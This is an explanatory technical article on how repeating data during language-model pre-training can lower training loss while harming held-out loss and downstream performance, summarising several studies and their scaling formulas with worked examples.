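# Repeated data in pre-training: why downstream performance can fall while pre-training loss improves

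## What does it mean to repeat data in pre-training, and which loss is falling?

Pre-training is the first and longest stage in the training of most large AI models. A neural network learns to predict parts of a very large dataset without human labels, and in doing so learns general patterns that later stages build on. The model almost always sees some data more than once, because developers may deliberately train on the same data several times, or copies of a document may survive cleaning unnoticed. This repetition usually lowers the training loss, which measures the model's prediction error on the data it trains on. But it can also make the model worse at predicting text it hasn't seen, and sometimes worse at the tasks people want it for.

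Most language models learn by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) so that the right token gets a higher probability next time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call this self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers.

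The loss for a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The loss for a stretch of text is the average over its tokens. Researchers also report loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. A loss of 2.60 corresponds to a perplexity of about 13.5, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 13.5 equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is a poor way to compare models that split text differently. Bits per byte mostly avoids this problem by dividing the total loss, measured in bits, by the number of bytes in the original text.

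The other common training task is filling in gaps. Jurafsky and Martin describe the procedure for BERT, an early and influential model of this kind. It picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides, and only the chosen tokens count towards the loss. Models can be trained in the same way on images, sound and video, by predicting hidden patches or stretches of a recording.

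After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the network, which means they continue to train all of it on a specific task, often with labelled examples and a small classifier on top. A linear probe is a test that takes less compute. Researchers freeze the network and train only a linear classifier on its internal features, so the probe's score depends heavily on what the network learned in pre-training.

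### Three measurements

Training loss, which is what "pre-training loss" normally means, is the model's average prediction error on the data it is training on, including repeats. As long as every token is new, this loss is a fair guide to how the model handles unseen text, because the training procedure computes the loss on each batch before it updates the parameters on that batch. This no longer holds when text is repeated, because the model has already trained on it.

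Held-out loss is the same error measured on data kept out of training. A copy of a held-out document in the training data could lower this loss as well as the training loss. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, set aside about 150 million tokens for evaluation and excluded them from both the ordinary training text and the pool of documents that they repeated. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, removed from their training data every window of text that exactly matched a window in the test set.

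Downstream performance is how well a pre-trained model does on the tasks people later use it for. Researchers may test it by prompting the model directly, fine-tuning it first or fitting a linear probe. A typical direct test is MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Held-out loss and downstream results tend to move together when models differ a lot, but small differences in one need not appear in the other. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, measured both and found the effect of repetition less clear in average accuracy over 22 tasks than in perplexity. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, also report both, but they score their 19 downstream tasks in bits per byte, which is a finer measure than the number of right answers and doesn't measure quite the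 same thing.

An example with invented numbers shows how the first two measurements can diverge. Suppose 10% of the tokens in a training run come from a small set of documents, repeated until the model has nearly memorized them, and the other 90% are fresh. A second run of the same size and length has no repeats.

| Loss (invented numbers) | Run with repeats | Run without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| On the memorized 10% | 0.10 | none in this run |
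| On fresh text | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| Reported training average | 2.35 | 2.55 |

The reported average loss for the first run is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 2.60 = 2.35. This is 0.20 lower than the second run's training loss, even though the first model's loss on new text is 0.05 higher.

The memorized tenth of the tokens lowers the average training loss by 0.25, which is a tenth of the gap between 2.60 and 0.10, while the damage on fresh text raises it by only 0.05. Memorizing just 2% of the tokens would be enough to hide that damage. If the other numbers stayed the same, both runs would then have an average training loss of 2.55.

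A developer who logs the loss on fresh and repeated text separately can tell whether the model is improving on new text. This doesn't work when the run repeats the whole dataset, because no fresh text remains after the first epoch (one full pass over the data). Only held-out data can then show how the model does on new text.

### How repeats get in

The most visible way to repeat data is to train for several epochs on the whole dataset. Fang and colleagues recall that language models were once commonly trained for a single epoch, while vision models were trained for many. BERT needed around 40 epochs over about 3.3 billion words. Larger language models now repeat data too. In their first training stage, the two Loopie models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) went through about 570 billion unique tokens of high-quality web text four times, for roughly 2.28 trillion training tokens. By contrast,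 *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run with a budget of 400 billion tokens and a mix of about 450 billion, so each source completed 0.89 epochs and the model saw no document twice.

Repeats also arise when developers give extra weight to sources they think are good. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) notes that developers commonly combine a few small, high-quality collections with a large web crawl. In another invented example, a source of 10 billion tokens gets a 5% share of a 2-trillion-token run. It has to supply 100 billion tokens, so the model sees it ten times, while it may see the web text less than once. A single epoch count for the whole run would therefore be misleading. OPEN-1B avoided this uneven repetition by weighting each source in proportion to its size.

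Other teams use the same mechanism to their advantage. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on web data that its publisher had already sorted into quality tiers. The developers repeated the best and the synthetic tiers for several epochs and left out the large medium-quality pools. In data-constrained experiments for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, the better results came from using several copies of the top 5% of the data by quality and one copy of the rest. But teams can also repeat data too much. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, reports that Poolside substantially cut repeats of the smaller high-quality datasets between the first model and the second by adding synthetic rephrasings of the text.

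Some data is repeated by accident. Deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies before training, takes a lot of computation at the scale of trillions of tokens, so dataset builders often split the data into shards and look for copies only within each shard. Copies in different shards remain. Fang and colleagues found that this left many exact and approximate duplicates in DCLM-baseline, a heavily filtered web dataset. They also found that quality filtering favours documents with more copies, so a filtered dataset can contain a larger share of duplicates than the raw crawl it came from. Near-duplicates, which differ in a few words, are harder to find than exact copies, and semantic duplicates, which make the same point in different words, are harder still.

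Video, sound and sensor data can contain repeats within a single recording. When a camera takes thirty frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a researcher cuts a heart recording into ten-second windows that start one second apart, each window shares nine seconds with the next. A search for exact copies would find none in either case, although each frame or window adds little to the one before it.

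### Counting tokens and compute

Four symbols cover most of the bookkeeping. *N* is the number of parameters in the model, *U* the number of unique tokens, *R* the number of passes over them, and *D* the total number of training tokens. When a run repeats everything equally,

*D* = *R* × *U*.

Papers differ on whether *R* includes the first pass. Lovelace and colleagues count only the additional passes, so their *R* = 3 means four epochs.

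In partial repetition, a fraction *f* of the training tokens comes from a repeated subset and the rest is fresh. If *R* now counts the passes over that subset, the number of unique tokens is

*U* = *D* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*R*).

With *f* at 10% and *R* at 100, *U* is about 90% of *D*. The average token appears only 1.11 times, even though a tenth of the training stream consists of documents that each appear 100 times. Such averages are therefore a weak guide to the effect of the repeats.

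Compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, is about *C* = 6*ND* for a network with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out the adjustments. A repeated token takes as much compute as a fresh one, whatever the model learns from it.

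To decide how to split compute between parameters and tokens, developers use scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is a floor on the loss that reflects how unpredictable language is. The second term is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers fit to many small training runs. The formula has no term for repetition. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) points out that the resulting allocation does not distinguish a token's first appearance from a later one, so four epochs over 5 billion tokens count the same as 20 billion fresh tokens.

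A rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work is that, for a fixed amount of compute, loss is lowest at about 20 training tokens per parameter. By this rule, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. If only 5 billion unique tokens exist in the target language or field, that means training for four epochs. The figure of 20 is rough. Chai and Xiong get about 25 for fresh data in their own set-up, and *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling laws, discusses how earlier studies arrived at conflicting ratios. Developers also deliberately train smaller models on more tokens than the rule suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The literature calls these models "overtrained", which refers to the token budget and does not imply memorization.

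Whether repeats help or hurt also depends on the comparison run. Chai and Xiong use two, both with a model of the same size. The first trains for a single epoch on the same *U* tokens, so a developer with no more text can use it to judge whether further epochs help. The second trains once on *D* fresh tokens, with the same compute as the repeated run, and its lead over that run measures how much the lack of new text hurts performance. A four-epoch run can easily do better than the first and worse than the second.

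### Why reuse is growing

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, tokens grow with the square root of compute, so a fivefold rise in compute calls for about 2.2 times as many tokens each year, and the supply of good text is not growing that fast.

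Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that the usable stock of public human-written text is around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They forecast that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, and sooner if developers overtrain heavily. Their estimate already allows for training on the same text more than once, which they say multiplies the effective stock by two to five. Chudnovsky and colleagues (2026) describe the high-quality public text used for frontier training as already exhausted.

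Filtering further reduces the supply of text. DCLM-baseline keeps only the top tenth of documents in a larger web dataset, as ranked by a quality classifier, so a developer who wants as many training tokens as the larger dataset provides has to repeat it ten times. Lovelace and colleagues add that datasets for mathematics, code and languages with little written material are often orders of magnitude smaller than the available compute could process. A developer with too little data can still train a larger model on the same text, but Villalobos and colleagues expect the gains to level off after the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute.

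## What happens when a small part of the data is repeated many times?

In large training runs, repetition is usually uneven, with a small part of the data appearing many times and the rest once. This can happen when deduplication misses a batch of documents or when a valued source gets more weight than its size can support. Controlled experiments have found that the harm can exceed the share of training spent on repeats. If a tenth of the tokens are repeats, for example, the model can lose the equivalent of more than a tenth of its training. The size of the loss depends heavily on how many times the data is repeated.

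### A tenth of the tokens and half of the model

Later studies take their design from Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained language models of several sizes, each on 100 billion tokens. Of these, 90 billion appeared once and the other 10 billion were copies of a small subset, whose size the researchers varied. A subset of 1 billion tokens (1% of the run) appears 10 times, a subset of 100 million (0.1%) appears 100 times, and a subset of 10 million appears 1,000 times.

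The researchers measured the damage by finding the size of a smaller model that did equally well without repeats. The damage was worst at an intermediate number of repeats, which for a model with 800 million parameters was about 100 repeats of 0.1% of the data. The paper's abstract gives the damaged model's equivalent size as 400 million parameters, while its results section gives nearly 340 million. The repeats therefore reduced the model's effective size by between half and almost three-fifths.

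The repeats must have damaged what the model learned from the other 90% of the data, because wasted tokens alone can't explain harm that large. A model that learned nothing from the repeats would still have had 90 billion fresh tokens, more than 110 per parameter, and a run that long suffers little from losing a tenth of its data. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a subset in the middle of the range is small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity. They connect the harm to weaker copying and to damaged induction heads, internal structures that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

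On this account, both ends of the range are fairly safe. With two repeats, the subset holds 5 billion tokens, and a second copy of a document is nearly as useful as a new one. With 10,000 repeats, it holds 1 million tokens, which a model of this size can store using little of its capacity. The harm also sometimes appeared partway through a run, with held-out loss rising and then falling again, a pattern known as double descent.

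The harmful range moves with model size. Hernandez and colleagues fitted a formula to each of its edges, where *R* is the number of times the subset appears and *N* is the number of parameters:

lower edge: *R* = 4.2 × 10⁶ × *N*^−0.56

upper edge: *R* = 5.1 × 10⁷ × *N*^−0.50

For a model with 800 million parameters, the formula gives a harmful range of about 43 to 1,800 repeats. The range starts lower for larger models. At 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, it starts at about 2, so a document that appears only twice would be in the harmful range. But this estimate extrapolates the formula to a model more than 200 times larger, which is too far to rely on when planning a training run.

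One warning sign is that the loss on the repeated subset approaches zero. On ordinary text, even a very good model has a loss well above zero, because the start of a sentence doesn't determine how it ends. A loss near zero on one part of the data therefore means the model can recite it. But it doesn't show how much damage the repetition has done, since a tiny subset repeated thousands of times also reaches a loss near zero and does less harm.

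### The same experiment at modern training budgets

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model for 100 billion tokens, which is the right amount for a model with 5 billion parameters under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Their 800-million-parameter model got 125 tokens per parameter, and smaller models got more, so the results are hard to apply to a run that splits its compute efficiently between model size and data. Effective model size is also an awkward unit for developers, who pay for compute.

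Chudnovsky and colleagues changed both things. They trained six models with 34, 48, 63, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters on a collection of educational web pages that the publishers had already deduplicated. The standard training budget was 20 tokens per parameter, and they also trained most model sizes with a quarter, half, twice or four times that budget. As in the earlier experiment, 10% of the training tokens came from a repeated subset. The researchers picked the documents in this subset at random, included each one *R* times and shuffled the copies in with the rest of the data. *R* ranged from 1 to 20,000. Runs with the same model size and budget therefore used the same compute and differed only in how concentrated the repeats were.

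Held-out loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than in a run without repeats (median 3.1%). Very heavy repetition did less harm, but the loss often recovered only partially. The median height of the peak was only 1.8% when measured from the higher of the two ends of each sweep, so a good part of the damage could remain even when a tiny subset filled the whole 10%.

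The peaks were broad, and each setting had only one training run, so the measurements don't show how much the loss varies by chance. To locate each peak, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a smooth bell-shaped curve to each sweep, with the repeat count on a logarithmic scale, and took the top of the curve as the worst repeat count. In place of multiple runs per setting, they rely on finding the same shape across model sizes and budgets.

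### How a 3% rise in loss wastes a third of the compute

To show what a seemingly harmless 3% rise in loss means in terms of compute, Chudnovsky and colleagues ask how much compute a run without repeats would have needed to reach the same loss. They call the difference compute-equivalent loss. If a run without repeats could have reached that loss with 70% of the compute, the run with repeats wasted 30%.

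For this they need a curve that links loss to compute. They fitted one to their six runs without repeats at 20 tokens per parameter:

*L*(*C*) = 2.365 + 664,700 × *C*^−0.317

Here *C* is the number of operations. The 2.365 is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

Training the 344-million-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. On the curve, a clean run of that size has a total loss of about 2.93, which is 0.56 above the floor. At the worst repeat count, the loss was about 0.65 above the floor. The difference of roughly 0.09 is 3% of the total loss, but more compute can't lower the floor, so the relevant comparison is with the 0.56 that compute can still reduce. The difference is about 15% of that.

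That reducible part shrinks slowly as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.317, so a 15% change in the reducible part corresponds to changing compute by a factor of 1.15^(1/0.317), or about 1.55. A clean run would therefore have reached the damaged model's loss with roughly 65% of the operations. The paper gives 67%, calculated from unrounded numbers, so the repeats wasted 33% of the compute.

If the repeated tokens had simply had no effect, the waste would have been around 10%, since they took 10% of the compute. The measured waste at the worst repeat count was 19% for the two smallest models, 21% for the next two, 26% at 153 million parameters and 33% at 344 million. In these runs too, the repeats reduced what the model learned from fresh text.

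The waste grows with model size partly because the same percentage rise in loss takes more compute to undo when a model is closer to the floor. The smallest model's loss is about 2.4 above the floor, so a given percentage rise is a smaller share of the loss that compute can reduce. Loss didn't rise more in larger models. Based on the curve, the 19% waste at 34 million parameters corresponds to a loss rise of about 3.5%, slightly more than at 344 million.

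The exact percentages are less certain than the peak itself. The curve has three constants fitted to six runs, and it differs from their results by up to 0.015. An error of that size would move the 33% by about five percentage points in either direction. Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the percentages as point estimates and the peak at intermediate repeat counts as the reliable finding. They also reproduce the peak in a simple regression model with no neural network.

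### The worst repeat count falls as models grow

The worst repeat count follows a formula that depends only on model size:

*R* = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × *N*^−0.96

Doubling the number of parameters therefore roughly halves the worst repeat count. For 344 million parameters, *N*^−0.96 is about 6.4 × 10⁻⁹, and the formula gives 147 repeats, close to the 155 or so that Chudnovsky and colleagues report for that model. Training length had little effect on where the peak fell.

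The table applies the formula to the six models at 20 tokens per parameter and adds the measured waste.

| Parameters | Worst repeat count (formula) | Size of the repeated subset | Compute wasted (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 1,360 | 50,000 tokens | 19% |
| 48 million | 980 | 98,000 tokens | 19% |
| 63 million | 750 | 170,000 tokens | 21% |
| 93 million | 520 | 360,000 tokens | 21% |
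| 153 million | 320 | 950,000 tokens | 26% |
| 344 million | 147 | 4.7 million tokens | 33% |

The most harmful subset is about as long as a short novel for the smallest model and nearly a hundred times as long for the largest.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, a common size for open models, the formula predicts the worst performance at about 8 repeats. If the model were trained on 140 billion tokens, it would do worst when 14 billion of them came from eight passes over a source of 1.75 billion. This is a realistic way to use a small, high-quality collection, so the prediction would matter if it held. But it is an extrapolation, because 7 billion parameters is about 20 times the size of the largest model in the experiment.

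The formula also breaks down past about 62 billion parameters, where it gives a meaningless worst repeat count below one. This happens because the worst subset grows roughly as *N*^1.84 while the token budget grows only in proportion to *N*, so the subset eventually outgrows the 10% of the budget available for it. Chudnovsky and colleagues advise against using the formula as an exact predictive tool for very large models. In their fit, the worst subset grows as compute to the power 0.93, a little slower than compute itself. This doesn't quite support their reading of the formula as evidence that a model's capacity to memorize grows faster than its compute. The shorter abstract they published for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning leaves out the comparison with compute.

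At 800 million parameters, the formula gives a peak of about 66 repeats, which is inside the band that Hernandez and colleagues found in the older experiment and not far below their peak of about 100. That is good agreement for two experiments with different text and very different token budgets. The two sets of formulas disagree for larger models, because the edges of the older band fall roughly with the inverse square root of model size, while the newer peak falls almost in inverse proportion to model size. At 7 billion parameters, the older band runs from about 13 to about 610 repeats, but the newer formula puts the peak at 8, outside that band. Neither experiment included a model of that size, so the repeat count to avoid there is an open question.

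### Fewer repeats, larger shares

Both experiments fixed the repeated share at 10% and found much of the damage at hundreds of repeats. A developer who gives extra weight to a good source is more likely to repeat it a few times, and may let it fill a third or half of the run. Chai and Xiong tested this milder repetition on models with 45 million parameters (excluding the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors), each trained on about 805 million tokens, or 18 per parameter. They trained separate models on web pages, code and books, and varied both the repeated share *f* and the repeat count *R*, up to 32. Each of their nine combinations had three runs, and each run used the same data order and starting parameters as a run on fresh text.

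Every combination ended worse than fresh text on every source. The heavier settings were expensive: drawing half of the tokens from a subset seen 32 times cost about 0.14 bits per byte. The size of the harm followed

excess loss ∝ *f*^1.63 × *z*^0.53

where excess loss is the gap to the fresh run and *z* is the number of extra passes divided by the unique repeated tokens per parameter. The fit explains 89% of the variation.

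For a fixed model and budget, the repeated subset contains *fD*/*R* unique tokens, so *z* is proportional to *R*(*R* − 1)/*f*. Substituting this into the formula gives *f* to the power 1.10 and *R*(*R* − 1) to the power 0.53. Within this range, the harm is therefore roughly proportional to *f* × *R*, the repeated share times the number of repeats. A broader set of runs, with models from 59 million to 2 billion parameters, gave nearly the same relationship, though with more scatter.

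Chai and Xiong use those broader runs to derive a rule for how much repetition a developer can use. On web text, keeping the excess loss under 0.01 bits per byte allows about 20 repeats when the repeated share is 10% of the data, and about 5 when it is half. For the smaller models, 0.01 is about 1% of the total loss. At a 10% share, halving that loss limit lowers the number of repeats allowed to about 12, and doubling it raises the number to nearly 50.

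This harm is about a quarter of what Chai and Xiong's formula for repeating a whole dataset would predict when scaled by the repeated share. It is also consistent with the peak in the other two experiments. For a model this small, harm peaks at hundreds of repeats, so it is still rising at 32. The *f* × *R* rule predicts that harm keeps rising with more repeats, so it shouldn't be used far beyond 32.

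How the repeats are spread also matters. Repeating half of the tokens twice and repeating a third of them four times leave the model with the same number of unique tokens and extra copies. Repeating a third four times was worse in all 18 paired comparisons, by an average of 0.004 bits per byte. This small difference did not appear in the first fifth of training and then grew steadily, so a short trial run would have missed it.

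One of Chai and Xiong's results is hard to reconcile with the peak formula. With 20 tokens per parameter and half of the tokens coming from a subset seen eight times, the excess loss fell from about 0.03 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 to 0.027 at 1.2 billion. Yet the peak formula puts the worst repeat count near 600 for the smaller model, with its embeddings included, and near 40 for the larger one, so eight repeats should be much closer to the worst count for the larger model. The experiments differ in repeated share, text and optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), and any of these could explain the disagreement. Until someone tests repeat counts past the peak at a billion parameters or more, the claim that it takes fewer repeats to hurt a larger model is safest for the sizes where the peak was measured.

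### What a loss measurement leaves out

All three studies measure the damage mainly by held-out loss. Hernandez and colleagues also examined copying and induction heads, but none tested the damaged models on downstream tasks, so the studies don't show whether a model that wasted a third of its compute also answers fewer questions correctly. They also used little or no regularization. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay or dropout, Hernandez and colleagues did not test regularization, and Chudnovsky and colleagues used one light setting of weight decay. A stronger setting might shrink or move the peak.

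The repetition was also more uniform than it is in practice. Every repeated document in a run appeared the same number of times, as an exact copy, and came from the same pool of text as the fresh documents. A real web dataset mixes pages that appear twice with boilerplate that appears thousands of times, and developers usually repeat a source because it is better than the rest.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied that last case in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. In each run they took a limited amount of text from one specialist field (code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medicine) and repeated it between one and seven times. One pass over this text filled 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the token budget, and fresh web text filled whatever the repeated text did not. Loss on held-out text from the same field was lowest after five or six passes for mathematics, four or five for code, and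 three or four for Wikipedia and medicine. Some repetition helps because it raises the field's share of the training data. When Li and colleagues held that share fixed, so that repeats replaced fresh text from the same field, fresh text was always better. Results for mathematics were only slightly worse with up to four passes, while results for Wikipedia got sharply worse after two.

With the share of mathematics fixed, loss on scientific papers and news stayed almost the same whether the mathematical text appeared once, twice or four times, so at these low counts the harm was limited to mathematics. The models had more than 100 training tokens per parameter, which should make repetition less harmful according to Chai and Xiong's results. Repetition might therefore do more harm in a shorter run.

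Repeating a small part of the data can help in some settings. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers on three synthetic mathematics problems: greatest common divisors, modular multiplication and matrix eigenvalues. Models learned faster and ended up performing better when they saw a small random subset of examples repeatedly, alongside ordinary sampling from the rest.

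## How many times can a whole dataset be reused before the model gets worse?

When a training run repeats its whole dataset, the model sees every token the same number of times, with no new text mixed in. Researchers long disagreed about whether this was wise. Most large language models before 2023 were trained for a single epoch (Muennighoff et al., *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023), and some researchers advised against reusing data at all. The evidence for that advice came from Hernandez and colleagues, whose model performed much worse when 0.1% of its data appeared 100 times. But Galactica, a 2022 family of language models for science, was trained for 4.25 epochs, and both held-out loss and downstream performance improved throughout.

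These results don't contradict each other. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small subset rather than the whole dataset, and Galactica's developers had no run on fresh text to compare with. Galactica may have been worse than a model trained on four times as much text, but still better than it was an epoch earlier. A model trained on repeated data can fall behind one trained on fresh text from the second epoch, but it usually takes longer to become worse than the same model trained for fewer epochs.

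### Four epochs at little cost

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a public web dataset. They always repeated the whole subset, reshuffled it after each epoch and measured loss on a held-out test set. In one group of runs, they kept each model's size and compute fixed and varied only the amount of unique text. The largest model in this group had 8.7 billion parameters and trained on 178 billion tokens in each run, of which 4 billion to 178 billion were unique.

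When trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens, that model had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than with 178 billion fresh tokens. Downstream results were similar for a 4.2-billion-parameter model, which the researchers tested on 19 language tasks with up to five worked examples in the prompt. They trained five models with different random seeds for each amount of repetition. Scores didn't differ significantly up to about four epochs, then began to drop. The rule of thumb that four epochs are almost as good as fresh data comes from these results.

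To predict results in other settings, Muennighoff and colleagues discounted repeated tokens. They assumed that each pass over the data is worth a constant fraction of the pass before it. Adding up the passes, with some approximations, gives the number of fresh tokens that the whole run is worth:

*D*′ = *U* × [1 + 15 × (1 − *e*^(−(*R* − 1)/15))]

The 15 is a rounded constant that they fitted to their runs. By this formula, four epochs are worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text, sixteen are worth about 10.5, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16. The average value of a repeated token, written η, is 1 if repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones and 0 if they are worthless. The formula gives η as 0.91 for four epochs and 0.63 for sixteen.

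A similar formula discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the amount of unique text. Its constant is 5.3, so extra parameters lose value sooner than extra epochs do. The discounted quantities *N*′ and *D*′ then replace *N* and *D* in the Chinchilla law.

### Why a discount cannot describe a model that gets worse

Repeated tokens are worth at least zero in the formula, so *D*′ can't fall below *U*. For a given model and dataset, the predicted loss therefore always lies between the loss after one epoch and the loss on *D* fresh tokens. The formula can't predict that a run will end worse than a single epoch, whatever constants are fitted. The discount on parameters doesn't change this, because it depends on the model and the unique text but not on the number of epochs.

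Muennighoff and colleagues had some runs like this, including models trained for 44 epochs whose loss rose midway, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss. They excluded such outliers from the fit, reasoning that better regularization should turn the rise into a plateau, so a formula that levels off would describe a well-run training job.

Chai and Xiong measured how often the formula's limit is broken. They compared 80 runs on repeated data with single-epoch runs of the same model on the same tokens. In 21 of the 80, the repeated run ended with a higher held-out loss than the single-epoch run, by up to 3.21 bits per byte, about three times the total loss of a reasonable model in their experiments. Fifteen of the 21 had sixteen epochs and at most 20 training tokens per parameter, four had eight epochs at 5 tokens per parameter, and the other two ended only slightly above the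 single-epoch run.

They also fitted two kinds of formula to all 175 runs in their main experiment. One discounted repeated tokens, and its typical error was 13% of the loss. The other counted repeated tokens as fresh but added a penalty for repetition, and its typical error was 3%. The discounting formula also did worse on runs with no repeats, because fitting the bad runs had distorted its other constants. For one small model trained on fresh text, it predicted a loss of 1.79, but the measured loss was 1.28.

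*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) provides similar evidence from another setting, fitting formulas to runs that combine natural and synthetic text. Removing the added penalty made the error 1.8 to 3.4 times larger, and formulas with a discount instead fitted no better than those with no correction.

### What a repeated token is worth, and what it costs

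Chai and Xiong's main experiment is a grid of five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters excluding embeddings. They trained each size on web text with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. They also trained each size for one epoch on small amounts of text, so they could get the value of fresh data from measured losses instead of a fitted law.

To get η, they look up how many fresh tokens would give the same loss in one epoch. If that number is *U*ₑ, then

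η = (*U*ₑ − *U*)/(*D* − *U*).

In one of the longer runs, a 59-million-parameter model made two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached the loss that 46.2 billion fresh tokens would give. The 25 billion repeated tokens were therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh ones, which makes η 0.85. This estimate is imprecise because the loss curve is nearly flat at that length. A change in loss of 0.002 bits per byte, which is about the noise between runs, would move η to as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

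Across the grid, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh data. After that, the value of repeated data relative to fresh data (η) depended mostly on the number of training tokens per parameter. By the eighth epoch, η had fallen only to about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter, but to zero or below at 5. Model size made little difference at equal tokens per parameter.

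The cost of repetition is the other quantity, and it compares the run with one on *D* fresh tokens. Chai and Xiong found that it follows

Δ*L* = 0.0203 × *z*^1.07 bits per byte, with *z* = (*R* − 1) × *N*/*U*.

*N* includes the embeddings, and *z* is the same as in partial repetition, except that the whole dataset replaces the repeated subset. The fit explains 96% of the variation in the 113 repeated runs where the harm from repetition was large enough to measure.

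A model with 300 million parameters and 1.5 billion unique tokens has 5 unique tokens per parameter. Four epochs give *z* = 3/5 = 0.6 and a loss penalty of about 0.012 bits per byte, roughly 1% of the loss. Sixteen epochs give *z* = 15/5 = 3 and a penalty of about 0.066 bits per byte.

These comparisons don't show whether sixteen epochs are worse than four, because each is with a different fresh run, and a fresh run sixteen times as long is much better. Chai and Xiong trained a model close to this example, with 252 million parameters and 1 billion unique tokens. Compared with one epoch, its held-out loss was 0.077 bits per byte lower after four epochs, 0.085 lower after eight and 0.076 lower after sixteen. Sixteen epochs gave about the same loss as four but took four times the compute.

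Chai and Xiong also report the epoch count at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

*R* ≈ 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24

This time *N* excludes the embeddings. The formula gives 5.5 epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300, so a developer who trains a small model for a long time can repeat the data more. Repeated tokens still have some value on average beyond the half-value point, so the model doesn't start to get worse there. In Chai and Xiong's fitted loss surface, though, the lowest loss for a given dataset is close to that point. With 1 billion unique tokens, the lowest loss is at about 300 million parameters and 5.6 epochs.

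The results above are all for web text. In a separate experiment, Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model on seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens of each. Loss was still falling on every source at four epochs, and on some at eight. By sixteen, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books hadn't risen. Loss rose more on sources with more predictable vocabulary (its correlation with word-level entropy was −0.89). The counts above also apply only when each pass covers the whole dataset before the next one starts, because replaying one piece many times in a row does far more harm.

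### Do larger models need fewer epochs?

Results conflict on whether repetition hurts larger models more. Xue and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models degrade more, but in Chai and Xiong's experiments, where half the training budget was repeated data, they degraded less. The difference comes from what each experiment keeps fixed as the model grows. If the dataset stays the same, doubling the parameters doubles *z* and repetition does more harm, but if the dataset doubles too, *z* hardly changes.

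Chai and Xiong tested both cases. They first trained eight models with 14 million to 2 billion parameters on the same 1 billion unique tokens of web text. The three smallest showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. The other five did, and the table gives their best epoch counts and the change in held-out loss compared with one epoch.

| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Best epoch count | Change after 4 epochs | Change after 16 epochs | Change after 32 epochs |
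|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 7.9 | 15.3 | −0.074 | −0.091 | −0.087 |
| 252 million | 4.0 | 7.9 | −0.077 | −0.076 | −0.056 |
| 511 million | 2.0 | 5.8 | −0.101 | −0.070 | −0.009 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 4.1 | −0.091 | +0.019 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | 0.5 | 3.6 | −0.090 | +0.120 | +0.496 |

The best number of epochs falls from about 15 to about 4 as the model grows sixteenfold. Every model is clearly better after four epochs than after one, but after sixteen epochs the two largest are worse than after one.

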